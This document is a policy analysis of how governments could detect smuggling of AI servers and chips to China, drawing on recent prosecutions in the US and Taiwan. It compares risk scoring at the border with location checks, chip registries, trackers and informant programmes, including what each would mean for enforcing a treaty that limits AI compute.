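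Super Micro's own compliance staff became suspicious and, as the orders grew, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The defendants allegedly got the holds lifted, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases showing that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. A better score would have added little here, because people with more information than any customs officer were already suspicious. Super Micro is not a defendant and said it had cooperated with investigators, as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters.

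### The other American cases

The best American argument for scoring is ALX Solutions, a Californian company that PC Gamer describes as a three-person outfit. US authorities arrested two people connected with it in August 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, the company was founded shortly after the licence rules for advanced chips were introduced. It made at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, which seldom need AI chips themselves.

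A simple rule could have flagged a new exporter that kept sending processors to freight companies in transit countries. The complaint cites export records, so the government already held much of this evidence, yet the alleged exports ran from October 2022 to July 2025. The rule might still have failed if it covered only declared AI chips, because ALX allegedly falsely labeled at least one shipment. The most telling evidence was in ALX's bank records, which showed no payments from the supposed recipients of the goods but numerous payments from companies in Hong Kong and China, including one of $1 million.

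*U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the US Department of Justice, describes Operation Gatekeeper, the investigation that includes Hsu's case. Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using papers that misdescribed the goods and their recipients. In a related complaint, prosecutors say buyers obtained chips by claiming to have customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. Workers in US warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with the name of a fake company, SANDKYAN, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

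A score that covered only declared AI hardware would have left these shipments out. A broader score would have had to pick them out from all American exports of computer parts. An unusually high value for the weight might have helped, if the declared value was accurate. An officer who opened a box would have had a good chance of noticing something wrong. Federal authorities did detain some of the goods, though the public account does not explain why. Prosecutors say that one defendant discussed inventing a story to get them released.

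Much less is public about Greg Lui, whom the FBI accuses of selling servers to the Chinese government. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges false paperwork and shipments through third countries. IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) identifies the countries as Malaysia and Singapore and says that Lui bought the hardware through a California company, Earthmade Computer, in 2023 and 2024. A risk score could have used the destinations, but whether it could have used anything else depends on what the false paperwork said.

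In another case, no customs score could have helped because nothing was shipped. Three people allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023 on behalf of a Thai company, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. One of them certified that the servers were not going to China and later paid over $20 million towards the order. He then asked the seller to add his partners to an email thread about its compliance review. The seller noticed that one partner's company was based in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. The chipmaker could not verify the Thai end user, and the sale collapsed. A second order, for 500 servers, which the same man placed in the name of another Thai company, also collapsed.

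This supports those who want controls at the point of sale, though the seller was lucky that the buyer introduced a Chinese partner by email, which a more careful buyer would not have done. The chipmaker's attempt to verify the end user is better evidence because it did not depend on that mistake.

### How the Taiwanese border seizure began

Taiwan's case is the clearest example of customs officers stopping AI servers. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged nine people, eight of them over the exports. The defendants include a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two people who worked for Super Micro. The scheme allegedly obtained 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips through a company called Flying Tiger, and 74 of them reached China. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 50 of the 74 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly,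 and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong.

The other 56 servers were due to go to China through Japan but never left Taiwan. Customs noticed something irregular and asked for the permit that Taiwan requires for exports of strategic high-tech goods, according to the ETtoday news report *快訊／海削6.8億！74台輝達B300走私中國 檢起訴9人最重求刑6年* (葉, 2026). It is unclear from public accounts whether a risk score, an officer or a tip drew attention to the shipment.

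It is also unclear whether the customs query led to the criminal investigation or resulted from it. Investigators carried out the first searches on 20 May and seized 50 servers, according to the Central News Agency of Taiwan's report *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人* (王, 2026). These were probably among the 56. US prosecutors had charged the manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office two months earlier, so Taiwanese officials already had reason to examine the company's servers closely. The seizure is good evidence for the value of routine border checks if customs acted first, but if investigators had told customs what to look for, it is evidence for the value of intelligence, with customs providing the legal power to stop the goods.

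In either case, the permit mattered because, as in Malaysia, officers could stop the servers without proving who would end up with them. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan* that breaking US chip controls is not in itself a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors relied on charges of forgery and breach of trust.

A spokesman for the prosecutors said in May that some servers from the earlier consignments had cleared Taiwanese customs and left the island, according to The Standard's *Taiwan probes alleged attempt to smuggle Nvidia chips to China*. Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong* reported that the suspects had allegedly given a false name for the goods and listed a country in North-East Asia as the destination. Customs stopped 56 of the 130 servers this network bought, or 43 per cent. That share is high compared with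 the other cases, but it comes from one network and cannot be used to estimate how many smuggled servers Taiwan catches.

The seizure probably left the smugglers with a loss, but that depends on what prosecutors mean by $21.2 million in illegal gains. The figure seems more likely to be sales revenue than profit, because it comes to about $287,000 for each of the 74 servers, which is close to the price of a whole server. If it is profit, the smugglers would still have been about $6 million ahead after losing 56 servers worth a little over $15 million.

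The evidence outside the declarations was stronger than anything on them. 王 (2026) reports in *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* that buyers of these servers had to be on an Nvidia whitelist and that an order of eight or more required a site visit. The data centre Flying Tiger named did not have enough power or bandwidth for 130 servers. Prosecutors say the Nvidia manager knew this, and knew the money came from Chinese companies, but emailed superiors that the check was complete.

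### Comparing the evidence

The table lists the information a score could have used when the goods moved. "Not public" in the last column means officials have not said what first alerted them.

| Case | What the papers said | Warning signs in trade records | Evidence outside trade records | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, about $2.5 billion; charges in March 2026 | Company-1 was the end user | Fast-growing orders; transit through South-East Asia | False leases, Chinese customers, dummy servers | Not public; company audits and a US government inspection came before the charges |
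| Lui, over $300 million; arrest in October 2026 | False, but details not public | Shipments to Malaysia and Singapore | Alleged sales to the Chinese government | Not public |
| Taiwan, 130 servers; charges in August 2026 | Servers were for use in Taiwan; export papers gave a false product and destination | Missing permit; transit through Indonesia or Japan | Unsuitable data centre, Chinese money, help from insiders | Customs questioned the last 56 servers, but what prompted this is not public |
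| ALX, tens of millions of dollars; arrests in August 2025 | Freight companies were the recipients; at least one label was false | New exporter; repeated shipments to freight companies | Payments from China and Hong Kong, messages on phones | Not public; investigators used export records |
| Gatekeeper, at least $160 million; Hsu's guilty plea in October 2025, others charged | False recipients; in the related complaint, generic computer parts | Perhaps a high value for the weight | Straw buyers, relabelling, over $50 million from China | Not public; officials detained some goods |
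| Thailand, $170 million order; charges in March 2026 | Thai companies were the end users | None, because nothing shipped | Unverifiable buyer, Chinese partner | Seller and chipmaker doubted the buyer; what alerted investigators is not public |

None of the public accounts of these cases credits a risk score. This is weak evidence that scores played no part, since officials have good reasons not to reveal how they choose targets. Still, nobody can cite any of these cases as a proven success for machine learning.

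Money from China appears in three of the six cases, and so does a buyer or end user who could not plausibly use the hardware. An agency that relied on declarations alone would have missed both signs.

### How many lawful buyers share the warning signs

A warning sign is useful only if it is much more common among smugglers than among everyone else. Officials have not published figures on how many lawful buyers of AI hardware show each sign, so the percentages below are illustrative.

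The most common sign is a transit country, which five of the six schemes used or planned to use, if Indonesia and Japan count. But Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also have real data centres, and companies there buy large numbers of servers. Suppose that 30 per cent of lawful shipments go to the countries on the list and that 1 per cent of all shipments are illicit. A rule that flagged every shipment to those countries would have a recall of 83 per cent but a precision of only about 2.7 per cent.

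Newly formed companies, such as ALX, are easier to single out. But many lawful buyers are also new, because AI is a young business and developers often set up a separate company for each data centre. A rule based on age would also miss any smuggler who bought an old company. The Taiwanese network allegedly took control of a company in Japan to use as a transit point, though that company's age is not public.

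Combining signs works better. Suppose that 5 per cent of lawful AI hardware shipments come from new exporters, 10 per cent are addressed to freight companies and 30 per cent go to transit countries. If these features were unrelated, only 0.15 per cent of lawful shipments would have all three. A rule requiring all three would catch ALX, or one scheme in six. If it also caught one in six illicit shipments, its precision would be about 53 per cent. However, the features are probably related, since a new reseller is more likely to use a freight company and to sell into a growing market. If 1 per cent of lawful shipments had all three, precision would fall to about 14 per cent.

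The rule would also have missed most of the hardware by value. ALX allegedly exported chips worth tens of millions of dollars, at most about 3 per cent of the total value in the five cases where goods moved or were ready to move.

Orders for more hardware than a buyer appears able to run may be the most useful sign, because few honest companies would buy that much for a building that could not run it. If an average server cost $300,000, Company-1 bought about 8,300 of them. At roughly 10 kilowatts each, they would draw about 83 megawatts before cooling, and an official could reasonably ask which power company supplied it. The Taiwanese order was smaller, but its 130 servers would still need nearly 2 megawatts at about 14 kilowatts each.

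Lawful resellers would routinely fail this test because they buy servers for other people's buildings, and so would companies waiting for a new site to open. An agency could ask the reseller for its customer's details and repeat the test on the customer. It would also need to get the power figures from a source other than the buyer, since Company-1 could allegedly produce false leases on request.

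Relabelling is the warning sign that customs officers are best placed to check. In the Taiwanese case, the suspects allegedly changed server model numbers as well as the product name, according to Washinmura's *3 Suspects in Keelung Face Detention* (2026). A vague description is weak evidence by itself, because honest exporters also choose wrong product codes and "computer parts" is a huge and mostly lawful category. An inspection can quickly settle the question, but it could not have done so for the Company-1 shipments leaving the United States.

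### Established exporters and staged inspections

Most scoring systems would have rated Super Micro as low risk. Gerut (2026) notes in Fortune that the company had earlier problems with export controls. But if it had one known violation in 10,000 shipments, its violation rate would be far below that of a small trader with one in 20.

Raising Super Micro's overall score after the charges would flag legitimate shipments along with suspect ones. If 300 of 10,000 shipments went to a dishonest buyer, officers who inspected all 10,000 would find nothing wrong with 97 per cent. Scoring each combination of seller, buyer and final site would make more sense. That would have separated Company-1 from Super Micro's other customers, but only if the exporter's filings named Company-1.

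The inspection that follows a risk score can also fail. For an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, the defendants allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas in the places where Company-1 claimed to keep its servers. The real servers had already gone to China. Some of the replicas later appeared in a warehouse that the US Department of Commerce was due to inspect, in December 2025 according to Nonproarchive. The broker and an associate had moved labels and serial numbers onto these replicas. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations, but prosecutors have not said whether the inspectors were deceived.

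A staged inspection does more harm than one missed case, because officials trust the result. Suppose a score has identified buyers of whom half are diverting servers. An inspection that catches 90 per cent of diverters and never accuses an honest buyer should be reassuring:

chance that a buyer who passes is diverting = (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 9 per cent

If staging means that the inspection catches only 20 per cent of diverters, the probability that a buyer who passes is a diverter becomes (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5), or 44 per cent. Officials who did not know about the staging would still believe the first figure, and the false label could lower the score of the buyer's next order.

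In the Taiwanese case, an email from a trusted manager was allegedly enough to release 130 servers, which suggests that an inspector's report can be false even without replicas. Agencies can reduce this risk by sending inspectors who do not depend on the sale, giving little notice and choosing the machines to test themselves. If half the servers in a warehouse were non-working replicas, switching on five at random would expose at least one about 97 per cent of the time. That test would not have caught the broker in the CNAS account, whose servers were real, but a second visit on a date the buyer could not predict might have.

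### Why these cases make scoring look easier than it was

The warning signs are easy to see now because the charges list them. An analyst in 2023 would have seen a new Californian company sending computer parts to Malaysia, along with many similar-looking companies. A rule built from the ALX complaint will flag ALX, so testing it on that case can't show whether scoring would have exposed the scheme beforehand.

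Detecting these schemes would have been harder with a trained model than with written rules. ALX's alleged exports began in October 2022, Lui's purchases date from 2023 and 2024, and the Thai orders came in late 2023 and early 2024. Prosecutors announced none of the six cases before August 2025. Unless BIS had privately confirmed other cases, a model in use during most of this trade would have had no examples of chip diversion to learn from. Analysts could still have written rules based on their experience with other controlled goods.

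Six schemes are also too few to support a reliable percentage. If a score flagged three of them, its recall would be 50 per cent, but the data would be consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent. Even a precise percentage would mean little, because the schemes differ so much in size. A score that missed only the Super Micro scheme would catch five of the six schemes but miss more than 80 per cent of the hardware by value.

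The six schemes are also only ones that investigators uncovered. They include compromising messages, email threads with Chinese partners, and work done in front of security cameras. More careful networks may use different buyers, routes and paperwork.

### A fair test on past exports

In a fair retrospective test by BIS, the score's designers would have to fix its rules, data and cut-off before they saw which shipments had led to investigations. A separate team would withhold the results of later investigations until the scoring was finished.

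BIS would also need to audit a random sample of the shipments scored as safe to estimate how many diverted shipments the score had missed. Inspectors would try to trace each machine by its serial number, see it running and confirm who was using it. Owners can lawfully resell or scrap old servers, so if a machine had moved, inspectors would need to follow the chain of sales to determine whether it had been diverted.

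Suppose the score ranks 20,000 past server shipments. Auditors examine the 500 with the highest scores and find 60 diverted ones. They then examine 500 chosen at random from the other 19,500 and find two. Two in 500 is 0.4 per cent, which suggests that the score missed about 78 shipments:

estimated recall = 60 ÷ (60 + 78) = 43 per cent

That estimate is very imprecise because the random sample contained only two cases. The 95 per cent range for the number missed is about 9 to 280, so the true recall could be anywhere from 18 to 86 per cent. If auditors examined 2,000 of the lower-ranked shipments and found eight diverted, the estimate would stay at 43 per cent but the range would narrow to between 28 and 64 per cent. That would require a total of 2,500 audits, more than the number of end-use checks BIS conducted for all products in fiscal 2025.

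BIS could lower the cost by grouping shipments by buyer, since one visit may be enough to check many of them, and by asking manufacturers which machines have contacted them for repairs or software updates. Grouping would widen the range for the same number of shipments, because one dishonest buyer could be responsible for several of the diverted ones. The audit would also have to include trusted exporters and buyers that had already passed an inspection, or it would miss a case like Super Micro's, as the score would.

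## How much detection AI governance needs, and what else could supply it

A government that only wants to make smuggling unprofitable might need to catch just one smuggler in five. Far more detection is needed when a government limits its own AI development under a treaty, on condition that its rivals do the same, because a few hundred missed chips could break the agreement. Border scoring might catch enough to make smuggling unprofitable on some routes. However accurate it becomes, it cannot by itself provide the detection such a treaty needs, because some of the relevant compute never crosses a border.

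### Three aims and the detection each needs

To raise the cost of smuggling, an agency has to catch enough smugglers to make the trade a bad bet. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, gives the condition under which a rational evader goes ahead:

chance of capture < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

For the $10 million sale considered earlier, the gain was $5 million and the fine $20 million, so the threshold chance of capture is 20 per cent. The earlier calculation gave 25 per cent because it let the smuggler keep the profit after paying the fine. The smuggler need not be caught quickly, since a fine two years after the sale still counts against the profit. But the threshold rises with how much the buyer values the chips. If a government valued them at ten times any penalty it expected, only a chance of capture above 91 per cent would deter it.

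If the aim is to limit a country's total compute, late detection helps much less, because the limit depends on how many chips arrive. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute. If officials had stopped half of them, China would have about a sixth less compute, assuming nothing replaced them. An agency with this aim should measure recall in chips, not shipments, and count only the chips it stops or recovers, because a conviction after delivery doesn't take the chips out of use.

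The hardest test for detection would be the treaty drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Other proposals are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight, four of which set a limit on training, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

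How much detection the treaty needs depends on the limit it sets. Parshall assumes that an H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second and uses 40 per cent of that capacity. At that rate, 400 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 37 days, while 20,000 chips would take roughly two years to reach 10²⁷. Even the looser limit would require a lot of detection. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so a system that accounted for 99 per cent of them would miss about 200,000, ten times as many as a secret project would need to reach 10²⁷ in two years.

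### Ten thousand chips in 25 shipments

Suppose a network moves 10,000 H100s in 25 shipments of 400 chips each, and the score performs as US customs' did in the 2012 audit, with a recall of 6.3 per cent and a false positive rate of 3.6 per cent. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.937²⁵ = 80 per cent

If every shipment gets the same score, the chance is only 6.3 per cent, because the score flags either all 25 or none. The true chance is probably nearer this lower figure, since shipments with the same buyer, product and route share most features. A network that used five front companies, with five identically scored shipments each, would have a 28 per cent chance of having at least one shipment flagged.

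Lawful buyers set off alarms too.

| Chance of an alarm over 25 shipments | Smuggling network | Lawful buyer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one, if alarms are independent | 80% | 60% |
| At least three, if alarms are independent | 21% | 6% |
| Any, if every shipment gets the same score | 6.3% | 3.6% |

A smuggling network is therefore only 1.3 times as likely as a lawful buyer to set off at least one independent alarm. An alarm somewhere in a long trading history is weaker evidence than an alarm on one shipment, which was 1.75 times as likely for a threat as for a non-threat. If an agency waited for three alarms, which are 3.5 times as likely for smugglers as for lawful buyers, it would miss four networks in five.

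The timing of the first alarm also matters. If officers recognised the diversion at that point and stopped that shipment and every later one, about 12 of the 25 shipments would already have got through on average, carrying some 4,800 chips, assuming the alarms were independent. Losing more than half the goods would probably ruin the smugglers, so the score would serve the first aim well. It would serve the second about half as well as perfect detection would. It would fail the strict treaty, because 4,800 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in three days.

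The better score from the earlier examples, with 80 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false positive rate, would usually stop the network at its first or second shipment if alarms were independent across shipments. But if all of a network's shipments got the same score, one network in five would get all 10,000 chips through.

### What a perfect border score would miss

A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre without moving any hardware. The declaration is accurate and the servers stay where the exporter said they would, but a restricted user still gets the compute. BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to stop companies from using remote access to evade existing restrictions.

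According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the control requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule counts linked data centres together, and it still applies if the operator changes customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that provided this much compute before the rule have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

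The rule gives BIS legal power over remote use but no automatic way to detect it. A customer that wanted 10,000 H100s could spread the work over 14 unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at each. It could also rent through a company with no visible Chinese parent. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest using cloud companies' billing records and usage logs to audit how much compute they supply to each customer. They recognise that cloud companies would have to share information, much as banks do to detect fraud, because each would see only its own part of the work.

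The rule's licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries also covers transfers within each of them. A Malaysian company that sells restricted servers to a buyer in Malaysia may therefore need a US licence. Customs has no record of such a sale, so border scoring cannot flag it, and BIS would have to learn of it some other way.

A border score could also help find chips that have already been delivered only if they moved again. Koopmanschap and Barten treat tracking new chips and finding hidden ones as separate problems, and expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as treaty limits get stricter. Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million are in China, and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million would remain unaccounted for after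 further research.

One classifier using satellite images found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Small clusters need only ordinary air-conditioning, so nothing visible from outside distinguishes them. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment could hide even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

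Parshall proposes using the electricity grid to find smaller groups of chips. A group of 16 H100s would draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American homes, and would run day and night. Few businesses have such a steady load. An operator could hide the group behind the meter of a factory that uses at least five times as much power, and Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough. If someone split 10,000 chips among 625 of these sites, inspectors would need about 1,125 random visits for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one group. Splitting the chips into smaller groups would make each group harder to notice, but inspectors would have more groups to find.

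Some practical evidence supports this. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing 20 to 40 kilowatts each, and the local utility used grid data to cut the theft by over 80 per cent. However, stolen power shows up as a difference between what the utility sends and what its customers' meters record, and an AI operator who paid the bill would leave no such difference. The method also depends on grid data that inspectors can trust, so it suits a government policing private companies better than one checking on a foreign rival.

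Risk targeting also can't detect chips that Chinese companies design, make and install in China, because those chips never appear on an export declaration. Treaty inspectors would have to monitor the fabrication plants, which are easier to find than small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten believe nobody could build a secret plant for frontier AI chips today, and expect that to remain true for the next few years.

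### Checking a chip's location

Many of these gaps would shrink if each chip could prove where it was. Advanced AI chips already contain a secret cryptographic key that can establish their identity. In a delay-based location check, a computer at a known site, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh message. The chip signs the message with its key and sends it back, and the server measures the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

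greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres of that server. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to estimate a chip's position by combining the delays to several servers.

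A fast reply is much better evidence of a chip's location than a slow one. Congestion or an indirect connection can delay a reply from a lawful data centre nearby, which would cause a false alarm. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could also add delay on purpose, use faster private lines to seem closer, or take over a landmark server. Even light in a vacuum would need about 17 milliseconds to travel from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and back, so a faster line could not bring a reply from Shenzhen under a strict cut-off of 10 milliseconds. But if smugglers stole the chip's key, another machine in Malaysia could answer for it and meet the cut-off.

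Smugglers could keep the chips disconnected from the internet, but that could also give them away. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which about 0.45 per cent a year needed replacing. At that rate, a buyer with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year to ordinary faults. If all 10,000 stopped responding, an investigator would have good reason to visit.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the system would cost under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, at most about 4 per cent of what BIS has requested for export enforcement in 2027. The check reveals a customer's approximate location but not its data or models. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional monitoring tool that could show which country chips are in, according to Newsroom America. Honest customers could use it to prove where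 their chips are, but smugglers would decline it.

Location checks work only after someone installs and connects the chip, but a tracker hidden in a shipment can cover the journey before that. In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed trackers in some chip shipments they considered likely to be diverted. Trackers can show the onward route that customs records miss, but only for the shipments officials choose, and they can fail if smugglers search for them. In the Super Micro case, the logistics company allegedly repacked the servers, which would have left behind any tracker in the original box. A tracker inside a server would have travelled on with it and kept working as long as its battery lasted and nobody opened the case.

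### Registries, audits and return requests

A registry gives inspectors a list to check against. BIS could ask for proof that a random sample of the listed chips was still in the right place. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that owners could send the chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If a share d of the registered chips is missing and BIS requests n of them, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is

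1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If a buyer had diverted 10 per cent of its chips, 29 random requests would give BIS a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If the buyer had diverted 1 per cent, BIS would need about 300. Random requests are therefore an efficient way to find large diversions, but not to rule out small ones. Unlike a risk score's, their error rate is easy to calculate, provided the registry is complete.

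That condition would be hard to meet, because resellers and foreign governments would have to report every transfer, and BIS has no such registry. The deadline may also be too long. A flight from southern China to Malaysia takes about four hours, so a smuggler might have time to bring back the one chip that BIS requested. Smugglers could also put the right serial number on another chip. Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests as highly effective, but that rating is their judgement rather than a test result, and it seems too favourable unless embassy staff also check the chip's cryptographic identity.

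The same check would improve visits to data centres. Inspectors could switch on a random sample of chips and have each one sign a message with its key. Replica servers with copied labels may pass a visual inspection, but they cannot produce a genuine chip's signature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes joint monitoring of the entrances to AI data centres under a treaty, so that chips cannot leave unnoticed between visits. It describes this as highly feasible within two years. Private companies would probably find continuous foreign monitoring much harder to accept than an occasional visit.

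### Sellers and informants

Sellers can detect some diversion before the hardware ships. Avellar and Grunewald want exporters to check risky customers more thoroughly, using software that searches company records for hidden owners and links to restricted parties. Only a few major distributors handle Nvidia's chips, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but they supply many resellers, and the checks would be harder to enforce there.

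Nvidia and the server makers are also generally not liable for a later resale unless they know the reseller plans to divert the chips, though they may not deliberately avoid finding out. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that accredited outside auditors could review the sellers' checks. No accreditation system exists yet, and an auditor chosen and paid by the exporter would have a reason to be lenient. The "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro charges shows why BIS might want to assign auditors itself.

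Informants could help with treaties as well as export controls. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower programmes among six ways to check that states are complying. These programmes need no new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a scheme has and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows about a scheme has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it. A scheme known to five people would then have about a 10 per cent chance of exposure. Parshall estimates that a training run of 10²⁶ operations, hidden in groups of 16 chips, would need about 130 host sites. If one person at each site knew about the scheme, the chance of exposure would be about 93 per cent.

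A small smuggling ring would be less likely to be reported, and a state could frighten its employees into silence. Rewards such as those CNAS recommends might make each person more likely to report. They would also attract false tips from people who wanted money or had a grudge against a competitor, so investigators would need other evidence before acting.

### What the Chip Security Act would change

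Congress could make some of these checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act, but had not passed the bill by early December 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions of the annual defence bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. In November, senators were considering adding three chip-security bills to the defence bill, including the Chip Security Act. Tim Scott's endorsement, which Political Wire reported on 3 December, improves the chances of at least some of them.

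Even if the Act passes, it may not lead to location checks. The Department of Commerce could choose audits or accept statements from companies instead, according to Newsroom America. A company's statement would be another document that a smuggler could falsify. The requirement in the House committee's text, which Rehman quotes, covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would do little about smuggled chips that stay where they are. Because of the one-year deadline, a law signed this month might not affect shipments until December 2027.

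### Using a risk score to direct other checks

The methods fail in different ways, which makes them more useful together.

| Method | Coverage | Typical error | Cost | Privacy | How smugglers could deceive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border scoring | Declared shipments in countries that share data | Many false alarms when diversion is rare | Cheap to run, expensive to follow up | Mostly uses existing filings | Accurate papers, new front companies |
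| Location checks | Connected chips with the right software | Slow networks and faults look suspicious | Up to about $12.5 million a year | Reveals approximate location | Stolen keys, compromised servers |
| Registry and audits | Registered chips | Samples miss small diversions | High in staff time | Inspectors see ownership records and sites | False serial numbers, staged visits |
| Trackers | Selected shipments in transit | Lost signals | Modest per shipment, plus staff to follow signals | Secretly follows a buyer's goods | Repacking, removal |
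| Supplier due diligence | Mainly the first buyer | Incomplete ownership records | Falls mainly on sellers | Sellers collect customers' details | Well-prepared front companies |
| Informant rewards | Anything an insider knows | False tips | Rewards and investigators' time | Can expose informants and innocent people | Small, loyal groups |

Unlike most of the other methods, scoring can start with records that governments already hold. It may be most useful for deciding where to apply the more expensive or intrusive checks. In the earlier example of 100,000 shipments, 1,000 of them diverted, the better score flagged 800 diverted shipments and 4,950 lawful ones. Suppose that 90 per cent of diverted shipments and 2 per cent of lawful ones then failed a location check. Among the flagged shipments, 720 diverted and 99 lawful ones would fail, so 88 per cent of those that failed would be diverted.

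BIS could instead ignore the score and investigate every failed location check. It would then find 900 diverted shipments, 180 more than if it used both tests, but it would also investigate 1,980 false alarms. Only 31 per cent of the failed checks would involve diverted shipments. An agency with few investigators might start with the shipments that failed both tests and work through the others as time allowed. The calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. That is more plausible here than when an analyst's judgement and a score are based on the same ownership records, because the location check relies on the chip's behaviour, not the buyer's paperwork.

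A score could direct audits in the same way, as long as BIS still chose some of them at random. Suppose 10 of 1,000 buyers are diverting chips, BIS can audit 100 buyers, and each audit correctly shows whether the buyer is diverting chips. If BIS chose all 100 at random, it would expect to find one diverter, with about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the better score flagged eight diverters and 50 lawful buyers, BIS could audit all 58 and choose another 42 at random from the rest, and it would expect to find about eight diverters.

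If smugglers had learned to beat the score, it would flag only the 50 lawful buyers. The other 50 audits, chosen at random, would still give BIS about a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one diverter. For an agency trying to make smuggling expensive, the chance of finding eight diverters instead of one may be worth that loss. Treaty inspectors would have a stronger reason to keep most audits random, because they must persuade a suspicious rival that they would have found a large secret cluster even if its owners knew exactly how the score worked.
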